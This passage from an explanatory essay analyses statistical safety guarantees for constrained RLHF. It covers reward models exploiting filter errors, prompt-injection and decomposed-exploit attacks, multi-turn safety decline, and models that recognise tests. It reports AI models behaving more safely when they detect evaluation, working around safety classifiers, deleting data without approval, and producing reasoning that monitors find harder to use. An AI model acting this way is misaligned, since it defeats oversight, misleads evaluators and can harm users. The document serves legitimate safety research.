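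The two kinds of error can also combine. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that generates N responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe response. The system then returns a harmful response 63% of the time with N = 100, and 99% with N = 500.

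Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 harmful prompts, with 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and a reward model from Safe RLHF. A separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the returned responses harmful with N = 1 and 13.4% with N = 256. With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, the rate at N = 256 was 6.8%. The harm rate therefore depended on both how many harmful responses the filter missed and how the reward model ranked them.

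This experiment selected among finished responses and did not train a model. Reinforcement learning creates a similar pressure because it favours high-reward responses and the constraint discourages only the harms that the cost model detects.

Staying close to the original model limits the damage. Let κ be the harmful share of the original model's responses that pass the filter, and let D be the χ² divergence, the average squared relative change in the probabilities of those responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that any policy restricted to responses that pass the filter has a violation rate of at most

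κ + √(D · κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 1%, the bound is about 11% when D = 1. Keeping it to 2% requires a D of about 0.01, which means changing a typical response's probability by only about 10%.

A fixed penalty based on the same cost model misses the same unsafe responses. With a Lagrange multiplier, the policy may exploit the cost model's errors more if a strict limit raises λ. For either method, the best remedy is to have people, or at least a judge not used in training, label a sample of the final model's responses. Those labels can also help retrain the cost model, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds.

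### Prompts that change after the test

Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. *Conformal Policy Control* adjusts for a change of policy by reweighting old data according to how likely each response is under the old and new policies. The developer can compute those probabilities but has no formula for what users will ask next.

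If the developer can predict the change, reweighting the test data is enough. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of the test prompts but will make up half of the prompts in deployment. Each medical prompt gets a weight of 5 and each non-medical prompt a weight of 0.56. The uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 test prompts provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

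A developer who cannot predict how the mix of prompts will change can assume a limit on the change. If no kind of prompt becomes more than five times as common, the violation rate can rise at most fivefold. To guarantee 1% after the change, the model has to meet a limit of 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 cases without a violation instead of 299. The developer has to assume that any entirely new prompt could cause a violation, so if such prompts make up 1% of traffic, they can add up to one percentage point to the violation rate.

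Constrained training can make a model more sensitive to such changes, because it tends to use up all the harm the limit allows. Suppose risky requests are 10% of traffic and the average cost over all traffic may be at most 0.01. In the answer-or-refuse example, dual ascent would train the model to answer one risky request in ten. If risky requests then rise to 20% of traffic, the average cost doubles to 0.02. A model trained with a heavier fixed penalty might have started at 0.005, which would double to 0.01 and still meet the limit. Training to a stricter limit than the real one, as HC-RLHF does, leaves a similar margin.

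### Users who search for failures

These bounds offer little protection against someone who looks for prompts that make a model fail. If a model's violation rate is 0.1% because one unusual phrasing always defeats its safeguards, anyone who knows that phrasing gets a harmful answer every time.

Testers often measure the chance that at least one of several attacks succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes such a test by the security company Gray Swan. The attacks were malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while it works. In an average scenario, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

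A developer can turn this into a chance constraint by treating all of an attacker's attempts as one trajectory. The result covers only attackers like those in the test. OpenAI partly addresses this limit by including attackers in the test that it did not use in training.

Some attacks contain no response that is harmful on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes outside testers who split a hacking task into requests that were each harmless and permitted. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A cost model that scores each response separately would assign zero cost to every piece of such an exploit, whether training used a penalty or a constraint. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, so this case may have added little risk. To detect the pattern,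 a developer would have to score a user's requests together, across conversations.

### Groups and topics with higher rates

A limit on the overall violation rate allows large differences between groups. If a group sends 2% of all prompts, half of the answers it receives could be harmful while the overall rate is 1%.

Anthropic tests its models on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests and Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. Most of this gap came from questions about illegal drugs. If every area had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's harmless rate on drug questions would be more than 13 percentage points lower than Opus 5's, although its overall rate was less than two points lower.

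How serious this is depends on the labelling rule. In many of the flagged answers, the model refused the request and discouraged drug use, but added practical details about reducing harm. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a strict rule, labelling a response unsafe if it contains any information that could enable harm, whatever the user's intentions. A doctor or a drug charity might label some of the same answers as helpful.

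The statistical remedy is to set a separate limit for each group. Sixteen areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. A 1% limit on each requires at least 299 cases per combination, even with no violations, or 33,488 in total. These limits protect only the groups that the developer thought to define.

Multipliers have an advantage here because training can adjust a separate one for each group. With fixed penalties, the developer would either use the same weight for every group or find 112 weights by trial and error.

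### Harm that accumulates over a conversation

A 0.1% chance of harm per turn becomes a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful reply over 100 independent turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that harm can accumulate this way even if turns are not independent. If the chance of a harmful reply at each turn is at least p, given that none has occurred yet, the chance of harm within T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of T times the average rate per turn, which is 10% here. Both bounds depend on the rates at later turns as well, but a test on opening questions measures only the rate at the first turn.

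Later turns in a conversation can be much more dangerous. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models, each against a second copy of itself that played a user with a harmful goal. Each conversation began with one of two harmful prompts, and a classifier labelled every reply. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and prompt.

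| Assistant's reply | Share labelled safe |
|---|---|
| 1st | 85–100% |
| 6th | 38–61% |
| 51st | 15–44% |

The simulated user's messages generally became safer over time, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions make further compliance more likely because they remain in the conversation. They also caution that the classifier can rate a message as harmless even when it still serves the harmful goal. The study used two prompts and fairly small models, so it is better evidence that safety can decline than of how far it declines in typical use.

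Other tests show a similar pattern. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns, and to below 4 for models specialised in medicine. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that frontier models that looked robust on isolated prompts could fail quickly in structured conversations.

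The decline seems milder when nobody is attacking the model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models on real conversations for undesirable behaviour such as flattery. The best model broke at least one rule in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening queries. All 15 models tested in both settings did worse on conversations, partly because a longer exchange gives a model more chances to break one.

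The straightforward remedy is to apply the chance constraint to whole conversations. If a test of 299 simulated conversations produces no harmful replies, it supports a limit of 1% on the share of conversations containing one, as long as the simulated users resemble real ones. Anthropic already reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, whereas OpenAI reports the share of safe messages in simulated mental-health conversations. If 99% of messages were safe and each conversation had 20 independent replies, only 82% of conversations would be safe throughout.

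Training can also help. The token-level method in *TRACE* learns only from single prompts, but it reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on five models to 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but still far above a 1% limit. A penalty can also cover whole conversations if it applies whenever any reply is harmful.

### Tests that a model recognises

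The bounds also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario. If a model recognises half of the test cases and always behaves safely in those, a measured violation rate of 1% corresponds to 2% in deployment. If it recognises 90% of them, the rate in deployment is 10%. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

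Recent models often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it observed as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that counts of these remarks may be unreliable. It cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations can make a model behave more safely even when the model doesn't mention a test.

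More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, keeping the earlier conversation fixed and using GPT-6 Astra to generate a new final turn. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. If the tasks were independent, this result would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor would flag no more than 0.1% of such tasks.

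Astra's reasoning suggested that it recognised a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if it had behaved safely in all of those tasks only because it recognised the test, the corrected rate would be only about 0.07%. Recognition that doesn't appear in its reasoning could have a larger effect. The monitor might also miss more misbehaviour than before, because OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

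Monitoring a model in real use avoids simulation. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It found certain problems, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But such data are available only after some people have started using the model.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that narrows a developer's safety claims when a model behaves differently in testing and deployment. It also notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests. This problem affects penalties and constraints equally, because both can teach a model to be safe only in situations that look like training.

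### What developers disclose

Chittepu and colleagues cite research from 2022 to 2024 that simply combines the outputs of two reward models, including work by DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's work used rule-based rewards for safety. Combining a helpfulness score with a safety score is close to using a fixed penalty. More recently, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, which could mean either a fixed penalty weight or one that changes during training.

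System cards contain many measured violation rates, but few of these rates estimate how often ordinary users encounter harm. OpenAI built several of its tests from cases its earlier models handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Anthropic likewise measures its rate of harmless responses on harmful requests.

Anthropic also reports how often its models refuse harmless requests, which exposes a model that looks safe only because it refuses too much:

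| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 0% |
| On claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 0.34% (± 0.06%) |

Under a 1% limit on harmful responses to these requests, the model would pass on claude.ai and fail without the system prompt. The weights are the same in both cases, so a safety test has to cover each configuration that people will use.

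OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity and Anthropic's capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons determine which safeguards a model needs. These thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas α limits how often it does harm.

OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, although its safety overview does not give a pass mark. A high-confidence constraint would fit naturally into these evaluations, and OpenAI could add one without changing how it trains its models.
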